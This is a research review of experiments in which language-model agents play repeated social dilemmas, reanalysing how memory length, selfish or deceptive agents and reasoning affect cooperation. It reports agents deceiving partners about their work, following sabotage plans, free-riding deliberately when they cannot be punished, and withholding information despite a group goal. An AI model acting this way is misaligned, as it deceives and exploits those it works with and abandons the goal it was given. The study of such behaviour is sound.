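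In one of the games without messages, a copy defected in round six to test its opponent. After that, one player would return to cooperation just as the other punished it, and by round twenty both were defecting every round until the end. The prompt gave only a 70 per cent chance of another round, and the payoffs were also different, so the random reversals may not fully explain the difference from Liu and colleagues' results. But Gemma's perfect cooperation in Liu and colleagues' games is clearly no evidence that it forgives.

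### The other three games

Most of the decline occurred in the three games other than the prisoner's dilemma. The first is a public goods game for three players. In the second, the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, but the player who claimed less gains 2 points and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. The third, which the researchers call a trust game, resembles an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma in which one player can earn 20 points instead of 10 by betraying a cooperator. The table gives cooperation rates, in per cent, with two and with eighty rounds visible.

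| Model | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4 → 4.0 | 92.8 → 12.6 | 92.7 → 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5 → 5.2 | 42.0 → 2.7 | 28.7 → 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.0 → 53.0 | 70.3 → 35.3 | 51.2 → 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.6 → 45.8 | 99.2 → 100.0 | 45.0 → 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.9 → 50.3 | 25.2 → 16.6 | 37.8 → 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.2 → 97.9 | 88.9 → 8.0 | 98.0 → 98.3 |
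| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 50.8 → 6.9 |

Liu and colleagues class 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "memory cursed" and say that all 18 declined severely. That overstates a few of the declines, such as Mistral's 3-point fall in the trust game. Others were large, but they do not follow from a fixed trait of the model. GPT-OSS-120B never defected in the prisoner's dilemma once it had a record to look at, yet it lost more than 70 points in each of the other games.

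### How one defection could end cooperation for good

The proposed mechanism starts when one player defects, which may happen by chance because the models' choices are partly random. Its partner retaliates. If the prompt includes a record of the last eighty rounds, both defections stay in it for the next eighty. Each player keeps responding to them by defecting, which adds more defections until the record contains little else.

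Renewed cooperation displaces past defections from a short record sooner than from a long one. Two rounds of mutual cooperation fill a two-round record but replace only 2 rounds of an 80-round record. This difference matters only for a player who responds to the overall pattern and occasionally tries cooperating again. Strict tit-for-tat would play the same way with one round visible or eighty, because it uses only the opponent's last move.

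Some of the models' written reasoning fits this account. With two rounds visible in the trust game, Gemma switched to cooperation to interrupt a run of defections. With eighty rounds visible, it wrote in round 256 that its partner always defected, and chose to keep defecting too. By round 500 of a public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning had shrunk to a copy of the last line of the record.

These examples don't show whether the models were drawing conclusions about their partner or just continuing a pattern in the text, as language models tend to do. After eighty rounds of defection, it is sensible to expect another, but both players expect it of each other, which can keep them both defecting.

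### Changing what the record contains

A longer record also makes the prompt longer, and models might handle long prompts badly. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the record in the trust game at eighty rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones of mutual cooperation. The table compares cooperation rates (in per cent) in this test with those in the main experiment.

| Model | 80 real rounds | Last 2 real rounds only | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real |
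|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |

The first and last columns use prompts of the same length, so length alone can't explain the collapse. All five models also cooperated more with the invented past than with only the two real rounds, so a long record of cooperation raised cooperation more than just removing old defections did. The benefit shrank as the researchers restored real rounds, and with forty of them Llama 4 Scout's cooperation was back down to 11.6 per cent. The researchers did not run this test in the prisoner's dilemma.

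Another test in the traveler's dilemma used an invented past that mixed cooperation with defection in roughly the same proportions as the real games. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 per cent of the time after a purely cooperative past and 3.1 per cent after the mixed one.

People show a milder version of both effects. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen partners and saw between zero and four of their earlier rounds with each partner. Cooperation peaked at about 60 per cent with two rounds visible. Students were more likely to try cooperating after seeing one round of defection than after seeing several, and a longer record of unbroken cooperation made them less likely to defect. Liu and colleagues cite this experiment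 as evidence that an overly long memory overwhelms people, but records of at most four rounds are weak evidence for that.

A longer record can also make models more likely to forgive a recent defection. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model an invented outcome, let them apologise to each other, and asked for their next moves. When told that one had just exploited the other, both copies of Mistral Large 3 defected in all 30 trials. When the prompt also described the round before that, including who had apologised then, both cooperated in 103 of 480 trials. Nearly all of these were among the 120 trials in which both had cooperated in the earlier round, so one such round was usually enough for cooperation to resume. But each trial was a single staged decision, so the test doesn't show whether cooperation would have lasted.

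The effect of a longer record also depends on the model. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), 100 agents moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. As the agents' record of play with each neighbour grew from zero to three rounds, cooperation fell from 89.9 to 7.8 per cent among those running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among those running on the small Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 27.9 to 76.6 per cent, so more memory doesn't always reduce cooperation. These numbers aren't comparable with those from fixed pairs, because the agents could walk away from defectors and could see their neighbours' latest moves even without a record.

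### Written reasoning

Liu and colleagues suspected that reasoning about the record reduced cooperation further, so they repeated the games and told the models to output only their moves. With eighty rounds visible in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time with written reasoning and 100 per cent without. For each model, the paper illustrates this effect with the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most, but reasoning could also increase it. In the public goods game, also with eighty rounds visible, Gemma contributed 53.0 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

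In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B kept cooperating longer without written reasoning, but its cooperation rate still fell to 25.3 per cent. It is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned before answering anyway. Some of the results without reasoning look wrong when three rounds were visible. In the public goods game, Gemma without reasoning contributed 79.2 per cent of the time with three rounds visible and 0 per cent at every other length. With reasoning, it contributed 71.0 per cent of the time at three rounds. Other models show similar jumps at the same length, so the three-round runs without reasoning may have used the wrong prompt.

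Written reasoning that stays in the prompt could also keep models defecting after the record of moves is gone. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, had four models play 20 rounds against an always-defect player, and shortened or cleaned the record late in the game. The forgiveness rate fell from 8.3 per cent to 7.1 per cent after the change. This is weak evidence about forgiveness, because the models had no reason to cooperate with an opponent that kept defecting. But cooperation fell by 8.3 points among models whose written reflections remained in the prompt, and by only 2.7 points among those that had not written any.

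Liu and colleagues counted words in models' reasoning to see how it changes as the record grows. GPT-OSS-20B used cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" 36 times per thousand words with two rounds visible and 15 times with eighty. Defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" also became slightly rarer. The model's reasoning therefore dealt less with shared benefits without showing more suspicion, although a player who has been defecting for eighty rounds would have less to write about cooperation anyway.

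They then tried to change the reasoning directly, by training Mistral 7B on 1,751 explanations from the public goods game that paid close attention to the future. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rose in all four games:

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Public goods game | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |
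| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 |

The researchers selected explanations for their style and ignored the moves that followed, but 98 per cent of the explanations that passed a strict style filter ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have simply learned to cooperate, regardless of its reasoning. It could even have learned to prefer the label A0, which marked the cooperative move in the training game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. Only the traveler's dilemma rules that out, because A0 is the least cooperative claim there and the trained model still usually cooperated, though 12 to 25 per cent of its runs collapsed into defection at some record lengths.

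In the trust game, training also raised cooperation from 37.8 to 92.1 per cent when only two rounds were visible, so it did more than remove the effect of a long record. Testing Mistral against a player that always defects would help to show what the model learned. Mistral should eventually stop cooperating if it learned to think ahead, but not if it simply learned to cooperate.

### One long-memory agent in a group of three

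In the experiments above, all players saw equally long records. Liu and colleagues also ran the public goods game with some copies of a model seeing two past rounds and others seeing eighty. Nobody told the long-memory agents to be selfish, and any difference in their behaviour came from what they could see. The table shows how often each group contributed, in per cent.

| Model | Three short memories | Two short, one long | One short, two long | Three long memories |
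|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 28.2 | 15.9 | 21.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.3 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.5 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.6 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Liu and colleagues describe the effect of one long-memory agent as "social contagion" that draws its forgiving partners into a cycle of punishment. The group averages only partly support this, because they include the long-memory agent's own defections. If the two short-memory copies of GPT-OSS-20B had kept contributing 47.4 per cent of the time, the group's rate would have been at least 31.6 per cent, even if the third agent never contributed. The actual rate was 28.2 per cent, so the short-memory copies must have contributed less.

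A single long-memory agent's partners probably did not reduce their contributions by much. In groups with two long-memory copies of GPT-OSS-20B, those copies contributed 5.0 per cent of the time. If a single long-memory copy contributed at the same rate, its partners contributed about 40 per cent of the time, and its own defections account for roughly three-quarters of the group's decline. For Gemma, the long-memory agent's own defections could explain the entire drop. Llama 4 Scout's groups contributed more with one long-memory agent than with none, which doesn't fit the idea that defection spreads to partners.

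The two-player trust game offers better evidence that partners react, since the paper reports each player's rate separately. Short-memory copies of Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 52.1 per cent of the time with each other, but 32.2 per cent of the time with a long-memory copy. The long-memory copy cooperated 12.9 per cent of the time. Three of the other four models showed the same pattern, with drops of 6 to 13 points, and Mistral was the exception. The short-memory player was always player one, and the two roles have different payoffs, so its role may explain some of the difference.

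A lone short-memory agent grouped with two long-memory ones contributed more than its partners in every model except Llama 3.3 70B, where all three nearly always contributed. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-20B, where the lone agent contributed 37.7 per cent of the time and its partners 5.0 per cent. Even a two-round record would usually have shown the lone agent that its partners weren't contributing. If the partners chose independently at that 5 per cent rate, about four in five of these records would contain no contribution from either of them.

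Although it kept contributing, the long-memory copies contributed about as rarely as they did in the main experiment, where all three players had long memories and contributed 5.2 per cent of the time. Each time it contributed, it lost half a point and the other two each gained half a point.

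## One selfish agent in a group with a common pot

In a public goods game, a player who withholds money to punish a free rider also hurts the other contributors. If the others all respond to one selfish agent this way, cooperation collapses and everyone loses. Cooperation continues if they keep contributing, but the selfish agent then profits at their expense.

### Three players and one pot

Suppose three players each decide whether to put 10 points into a pot or keep them. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all three. Huynh and colleagues used these numbers in one version of their ten-round games. The table gives each player's gain or loss compared with a round in which nobody contributes.

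| Players contributing | Each contributor | Each player who keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.00 | – |
| 2 | 3.33 | 13.33 |
| 1 | −3.33 | 6.67 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A contribution of 10 points becomes 20, which is split equally among the three players, so each gets 6.67. The contributor therefore loses a net 3.33 points, whatever the others do.

Suppose player A never contributes and player B wants to punish A. B can only do this by keeping the 10 points. A then loses 6.67 points, but so does C, who contributed, and B gains 3.33. Punishing A is the same move as free-riding and earns B the same number of points, so C can't tell which B intended. If the three played separate two-player games instead, B and C could defect only against A and keep cooperating with each other.

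Over ten rounds, the damage depends on how B and C respond to A. The table compares two simple rules.

| What B and C do | B and C, each | A | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good after any defection | 3.33 | 13.33 | 20 |
| Continue as long as one other player contributes | 33.3 | 133.3 | 200 |
| (All three contribute throughout) | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Under the first rule, which is grim trigger for a group, cooperation collapses after one round. Under the second, B and C preserve two-thirds of the group's possible gains, but most of that goes to A.

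The stricter rule is better at deterring a selfish agent that plans ahead. A would do best against it by contributing for nine rounds and defecting in the last, for 103.3 points, whereas A does best against the patient rule by never contributing. But if A defects regardless of incentives, B and C each give up 30 points under the strict rule to punish A without changing its behavior.

Patience is also hard to keep up because, with A out of the game, B and C face a smaller prisoner's dilemma. They get 3.33 each if both contribute and nothing if neither does. If only one contributes, the defector gets 6.67 and the contributor loses 3.33.

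Whether it makes sense to keep contributing alongside a defector depends on the multiplier. With *k* contributors in a group of *N* and a multiplier of *r*, contributors do better than under universal defection only if *kr*/*N* is greater than 1. Huynh and colleagues used multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. With one defector in a group of three, the two contributors each end up 9.33 points better off than under universal defection at the highest multiplier, but 2.67 points worse off at the lowest. The models contributed more often when the multiplier was higher.

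### Decline without a selfish player

Contributions can also fall when nobody is fully selfish, because conditional cooperators tend to give a little less than the others' average. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) concluded in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* that this is the main reason contributions decline in repeated play.

A simple calculation shows how imperfect matching and a free rider combine. Suppose each contributor gives 10 points in the first round, then bases each later contribution on the others' average contribution in the previous round. The table shows how much each contributor gives.

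| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players who give 90 per cent of the others' average | 10 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Two who match the average exactly, one who gives nothing | 10 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| Two who give 90 per cent of the average, one who gives nothing | 10 | 4.5 | 0.9 | under 0.01 |
| Four who match the average exactly, one who gives nothing | 10 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

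Imperfect matching alone causes a slow decline. In a group of three, a free rider halves the other two members' contributions every round even if they match perfectly, because each matches the average of one contributor and one person who gave nothing. In a group of five, a free rider lowers that average less, so contributions decline more slowly.

Language models' contributions fall too. In the three-player games of Huynh and colleagues, roughly 40 to 60 per cent of players contributed at first, and fewer did later. If half the players contribute and choose independently, seven out of eight groups will have a defector from the start. The players knew that the game would end after ten rounds, which could explain a drop near the end, but not the steep fall within the first few rounds of the games with Vietnamese prompts.

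### A free rider that the others keep supporting

Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran a group game in which exploitation was more common than collapse. Four copies of Gemma 3 12B shared an orchard for 30 rounds. In each round, an agent could harvest and split the apples equally with the other harvesters, or clean up waste for no reward. Waste grew by 8 units a round, and each cleaner removed 4, so the group needed about two cleaners a round. If too much waste built up, the apple supply shrank and eventually reached zero.

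Each group had four agents, three with the same instruction and one with a different instruction. Deceptive agents were told to mislead the others for their own benefit, benevolent agents to avoid taking advantage of anyone, and neutral agents simply to maximise their own payoff. The table shows points per round for the lone agent, then for each of its three partners.

| Lone agent and partners | With public messages | Without messages |
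|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, among benevolent | 7.13 and 1.38 | 3.76 and 2.14 |
| Deceptive, among neutral | 7.87 and 1.21 | 3.92 and 2.03 |
| Neutral, among benevolent | 1.50 and 2.39 | 4.03 and 1.72 |

When agents could send messages, a deceptive agent took about two-thirds of the group's earnings. It claimed to be cleaning in 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested. Its partners cleaned in 71 to 78 per cent of rounds with messages, compared with 62 to 63 per cent without them. Three agents that each clean three-quarters of the time supply more than two cleaners a round on average, enough to maintain the orchard without the fourth.

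Groups with a deceptive agent earned more in total when they could exchange messages than when they couldn't, and more than the groups that mixed only neutral and benevolent agents. The deceptive agent's partners did the work while it collected the apples.

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the same instruction to deceive lowered an agent's score. A deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points a round against a neutral one, while two neutral agents averaged 2.33 each. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to reciprocity, since a player can refuse to cooperate with a single deceiver but can't stop one member of a group from benefiting from a clean orchard.

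In the last row of the table, a neutral agent among benevolent partners earned 4.03 points a round without messages, slightly more than a deceptive agent in the same position. Pursuing a high payoff was enough to exploit the others, even without deception. Lying became an advantage only when the agents could talk, because the neutral agent was then mostly honest about harvesting and its earnings fell to 1.50.

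### A greedy newcomer at the lake

In the games above, a selfish agent cannot damage the pot itself, which starts afresh in every round or recovers when enough agents clean. A fish stock is different, because overfishing this month leaves fewer fish for the next. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. Starting with a full lake, the group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. Two other versions use the same mathematics for sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river.

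Piatti and colleagues tested what one selfish agent does to an established group. Four copies of GPT-4o had three months to settle on a way of sharing. A fifth, given no information about those months, then joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare.

| | Five ordinary agents | Four ordinary agents and a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted all 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
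| Average survival in months | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average catch per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Catches above the sustainable limit | 10.8% | 15.7% |

With five runs of each version, the survival rates correspond to 8 of 15 runs without the newcomer and 5 of 15 with it. A difference of three runs could easily be chance. Even without a newcomer, GPT-4o preserved the pasture in only one of five runs and the river in two, though it kept the fishery going in all five.

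In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, and the others then persuaded it to take less. Restraint is partly in its own interest, since an agent that wants as many fish as possible over a year must leave some alive. In the pot with a multiplier of 2, by contrast, no argument about the pot's future would give A a reason to contribute.

### Six ways to be uncooperative

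In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) ran GovSim with four agents for 12 rounds. They made the one selfish agent harder to reform by giving it an uncooperative plan. The plans covered six kinds of behaviour: openly taking too much, promising restraint while overfishing, threatening to empty the lake, punishing others for exceeding a limit, taking a large share early, and hoarding for fear of shortage.

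Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote several plans for each behaviour, discarded those that broke the rules, chose the most effective, and revised it after every round. On a composite measure of group health, where a perfectly cooperative group scores 100, groups scored 51.1 when the uncooperative agent followed an unrefined plan and 16.1 when it followed a fully developed one.

The table compares cooperative groups with groups that included one uncooperative agent, averaged over the six behaviours. Overuse is the percentage of catches above the sustainable limit.

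| Model | Rounds survived: cooperative | Rounds survived: one uncooperative | Overuse: cooperative | Overuse: one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 76.7 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24.4 | 31.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 | 80.0 |

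Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise these results by saying that groups of cooperative agents are perfectly stable and that groups with any uncooperative agent collapse within one to seven rounds. But only the two GPT models had a perfect baseline of 12 rounds with no overuse. Mistral 7B emptied the lake in the first round with or without an uncooperative agent, so its collapse isn't evidence of what one such agent can do. The two GPT models provide the best evidence, and their groups lasted about half as long or less when an agent was uncooperative.

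### Depletion or contagion?

The lake can collapse even if the other three agents never change their behaviour. In the GPT groups' cooperative baseline, each agent collected 120 tons over 12 rounds, or 10 a round. In one of the published plans for open greed, the agent takes 25 tons a round. If the other three keep taking 10 each, the stock shrinks as follows.

| Round | Tons at the start | Total catch | Tons left | Sustainable catch per agent |
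|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 3.8 |

The fish run out in the fourth round, even though no one has retaliated or copied the greedy agent. The other three agents still catch 10 tons each, but from round three that exceeds the sustainable limit, so they count as overusers too. Over the four rounds, 10 of the 16 attempted catches, or 62.5 per cent, would be too large. A high overuse figure is therefore poor evidence that selfishness has spread.

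Groups of GPT models lasted longer than this and had less overuse. Either the cooperative agents cut their catches to protect the lake, or the uncooperative one took less than 25 tons under some of the six plans. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report group averages but not each agent's catch, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. Liu and colleagues' trios with one long-memory agent have the same problem because the group average includes that agent's own defections.

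The greedy plan is also more destructive than self-interest requires. In the calculation above, the greedy agent catches at most 100 tons before the lake is empty, less than the 120 it would have had by cooperating. An agent that cared only about its catch would do better to take 20 tons a round while the others took 10 each. The total would be exactly 50, so the lake would refill every time, and the agent would collect 240 tons over 12 rounds. The instructions for the greedy behaviour included depleting the lake as quickly as possible, which describes sabotage more than the pursuit of gain.

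The plan for punishment comes closest to grim trigger. In the published example, the agent threatens to take 40 tons in every remaining round if anyone ever takes more than 8. Agents in the stable GPT groups took 10 tons, so ordinary cooperation could set off the punishment. If the other three kept taking 10 tons each from a full lake, it would be empty by the second round of punishment, which would hurt everyone, as punishment does with the common pot.

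### One large catch by a careless agent

An agent can overfish without being told to be selfish. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the GovSim fishery experiments and added GPT-4o Mini, which didn't sustain the lake, to groups of models that usually did. All agents had the same neutral instructions. When all five agents were GPT-4o Mini, each took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake.

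| Group | Average months survived | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek V3, 1 GPT-4o Mini | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o Mini | 3.7 | 32.3 |
| 3 DeepSeek V3, 2 GPT-4o Mini | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek V3, 3 GPT-4o Mini | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek V3, 4 GPT-4o Mini | 1.3 | 23.6 |

In groups with four stronger agents, GPT-4o Mini overfished in the first month, then reduced its catch after the others objected. Curvo and colleagues take this as a sign that capable models can teach weaker ones to cooperate. But the groups that combined GPT-4o Mini with four GPT-4 Turbo agents still collapsed within four months, while five GPT-4 Turbo agents on their own had sustained the lake perfectly.

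One likely reason is that a single large catch is enough to destroy the lake if the group returns to its old limit too soon. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the other four take 10 each, the lake has 40 tons left, which double to 80. If everyone then returns to the usual 10 tons, the group takes 50 and leaves 30, which double to 60. It takes 50 again and leaves 10, which double to 20, and the fish run out in the fourth month. Agents would then catch an average of 36 tons each, close to the 32.3 that the groups with GPT-4 Turbo caught.

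The DeepSeek groups survived because the DeepSeek agents cut back further, taking less than their share when the lake needed to recover. Retaliating, or even keeping to the normal limit, would have ended the game. This restraint lowered the average catch to 95.9 tons, compared with 119.4 in an all-DeepSeek group. The agents did not always propose cutting back enough. In a conversation that Curvo and colleagues print, one still proposes 10 tons each after GPT-4o Mini has taken 20, which would have been too much.

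Each group had three runs, so the difference between DeepSeek and GPT-4 Turbo may not be reliable. Of the three runs with two GPT-4o Mini agents, one lasted all 12 months and the other two ended in the third and fourth months.

### Free-riding that nobody asked for

GPT-4o Mini may have overfished because it misjudged the lake. Reasoning models provide clearer examples of deliberate free-riding. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the experimenter multiplied contributions by 1.6. The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal. Each round, the agents could also choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members couldn't.

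| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of decisions to give 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The o1 models free-rode in more than half of their decisions, and contributions in the o1-mini groups eventually fell to zero. o1-mini wrote in its reasoning that it could earn more by giving nothing, since the group it had joined could not punish it. The models without built-in reasoning never gave so little, and their explanations more often mentioned the benefit to the group.

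The title's claim that reasoning models become free riders goes further than the data. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o3-mini at medium effort never gave 5 tokens or fewer. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each. The prompt also named the public goods game, which would cue the textbook analysis in a model trained on it, and the models whose defection rate rose did refer to the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave Llama and o1-mini a story version of the prompt, the contrast between the two models largely remained.

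An agent with no stated goal may reasonably assume that it should earn as much as possible for itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed this ambiguity by giving ten copies of a model the goal of maximising the group's revenue. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could request pieces, send copies of its own, and submit finished tasks. Sending a piece cost the sender nothing and earned it nothing.

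A simple policy of asking for everything, answering every request and submitting at once completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To see where models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests or the answers. A poor result with automatic requests suggests that agents fail to share, while a poor result with automatic answers suggests that they fail to ask or submit. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the simple policy's total.

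| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

The three OpenAI models did very well when the system shared information for them and badly when they had to share it themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information by choice. The models' private reasoning supports this, and a small payment for each honest answer improved their cooperation.

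Automatic requests should have helped o3-mini, but they cut its output by two-thirds. In the ordinary game, it answered 94.6 per cent of requests honestly and completed half of the possible tasks. A general tendency to withhold information would have appeared in both versions. The o3-mini agents exchanged relatively few messages in the ordinary game, so they may have handled a few requests well and a longer list badly. This can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5 Mini, which answered only 45.4 per cent of requests in the ordinary game.

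These two studies show that some models defect or withhold help even when not told to be selfish. But every agent in a group was a copy of the same model, so neither study shows how one such agent would affect partners inclined to cooperate.

### Mixing cooperative and selfish models

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put different models in the same group. Five agents played 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. The prompt told every agent to maximise its own earnings, but the models acted on this goal very differently. In groups of identical agents without communication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always contributed something, Grok 3 did so 16 per cent of the time, and Qwen Plus never did.

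Those baseline rates are rough. When the researchers repeated the same condition in a test of communication, Gemini 2.5 Flash's contribution rate fell from 96 to 55.5 per cent and DeepSeek V3's rose from 64 to 97 per cent. The researchers also count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude scored perfectly in the baseline while contributing an average of only 10 tokens out of 20.

In most of the mixed groups, an elected manager could reward and punish the others, and nearly everyone contributed. Seyedin and colleagues then removed the manager but still let the agents send messages. Six groups each had one agent from five of the six models, with a different model left out each time, and a seventh had four copies of Claude and one Qwen. The last column of the table is a benchmark, calculated by averaging how often the same models contributed when they could send messages but played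 only with their own copies.

| Group | Contributed something (%) | Average contribution (of 20) | Benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude, one Qwen | 99.5 | 19.5 | 92.4 |
| All models except Qwen | 99.5 | 18.2 | 97.6 |
| All except Gemini | 90.0 | 12.5 | 91.4 |
| All except DeepSeek | 86.5 | 12.9 | 90.0 |
| All except Grok | 85.5 | 17.1 | 91.0 |
| All except GPT-4o | 84.0 | 16.8 | 90.0 |
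| All except Claude | 80.5 | 12.9 | 90.0 |

The four Claude agents made Qwen contribute more often. Among copies of itself, Qwen contributed 62 per cent of the time when it could send messages. In the group with Claude, the agents refused to contribute in only one of 200 decisions across the two trials, so Qwen contributed in at least 39 of its 40 turns.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group without a manager can cope with one defector but not two, counting Grok and Qwen as the defectors. The payoffs may explain why. If four out of five agents contribute everything, each of the four ends the round with 25.6 tokens, more than the 20 it would have if nobody contributed. If only three do, each of the three ends with 19.2, which is less than if nobody contributed.

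The group without Grok doesn't fit this rule, because its agents contributed just 85.5 per cent of the time even though Qwen was the only defector. Grok is also an odd choice for the second defector, because it contributed 95 per cent of the time among its own copies once they could talk. Four copies of Claude may be better at restraining Qwen than four different models, since they are likely to agree on how much to give and send consistent messages about it.

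Grok's behaviour in the mixed groups is the best sign that defection can spread between agents who share a common pot. In every group with both Grok and Qwen, both agents' contributions fell towards zero by round 20. Without Qwen, Grok's contributions declined only modestly. Grok may have been responding to Qwen's free-riding, although each group played only two trials.

In at least two of the groups, the other models seem to have kept contributing despite being exploited. In the group without Grok, the average contribution of 17.1 tokens is almost exactly what would result from giving all 20 in 85.5 per cent of decisions and nothing in the rest, so agents gave either everything or nothing. There were 29 refusals in 200 decisions, and Qwen, which had 40 turns, could have made all of them. The group without GPT-4o shows the same all-or-nothing pattern, with 32 refusals. It contained both Grok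 and Qwen, and if the refusals were theirs, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini kept giving all 20 tokens to the end, even in rounds when each of them would have been better off if nobody had contributed.

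## Many two-player games at once: small societies and networks

Agents that play separate two-player games can punish a selfish agent without hurting anyone else. Suppose each of five agents plays ten rounds with each of the other four, with the standard payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. Four are willing to cooperate, and the fifth always defects. The table shows total points for three ways the four might respond.

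| What the other four do | Each of the four | Always-defect player | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play tit-for-tat in each game separately | 99 | 56 | 452 |
| Cooperate with everyone in every round | 90 | 200 | 560 |
| Defect against everyone once anyone has defected | 45 | 56 | 236 |
| (All five cooperate) | 120 | 120 | 600 |

A tit-for-tat player earns 30 points with each of the three others like it and 9 against the defector, for a total of 99, which is 21 fewer than if all five cooperated. The defector earns 14 points in each of its four games, for a total of 56, which is less than half of what it could have earned by cooperating. The other four cooperate with each other just as they would without the defector.

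If the four defect against everyone after the first defection, the defector still earns 56, because each partner treats it as before. But the four also defect against each other, so each of them loses another 54 points.

Targeted retaliation works even when cooperators are in the minority. Two tit-for-tat players in a group with three always-defect players earn 57 points each (30 with each other and 9 against each defector), while the defectors earn 48. If one of the two switched to always defecting, it would earn only 44. So one tit-for-tat partner is enough to make conditional cooperation worthwhile. In the public goods games of Seyedin and colleagues, by contrast, two free riders in a group of five left full contributors worse off than if nobody had contributed.

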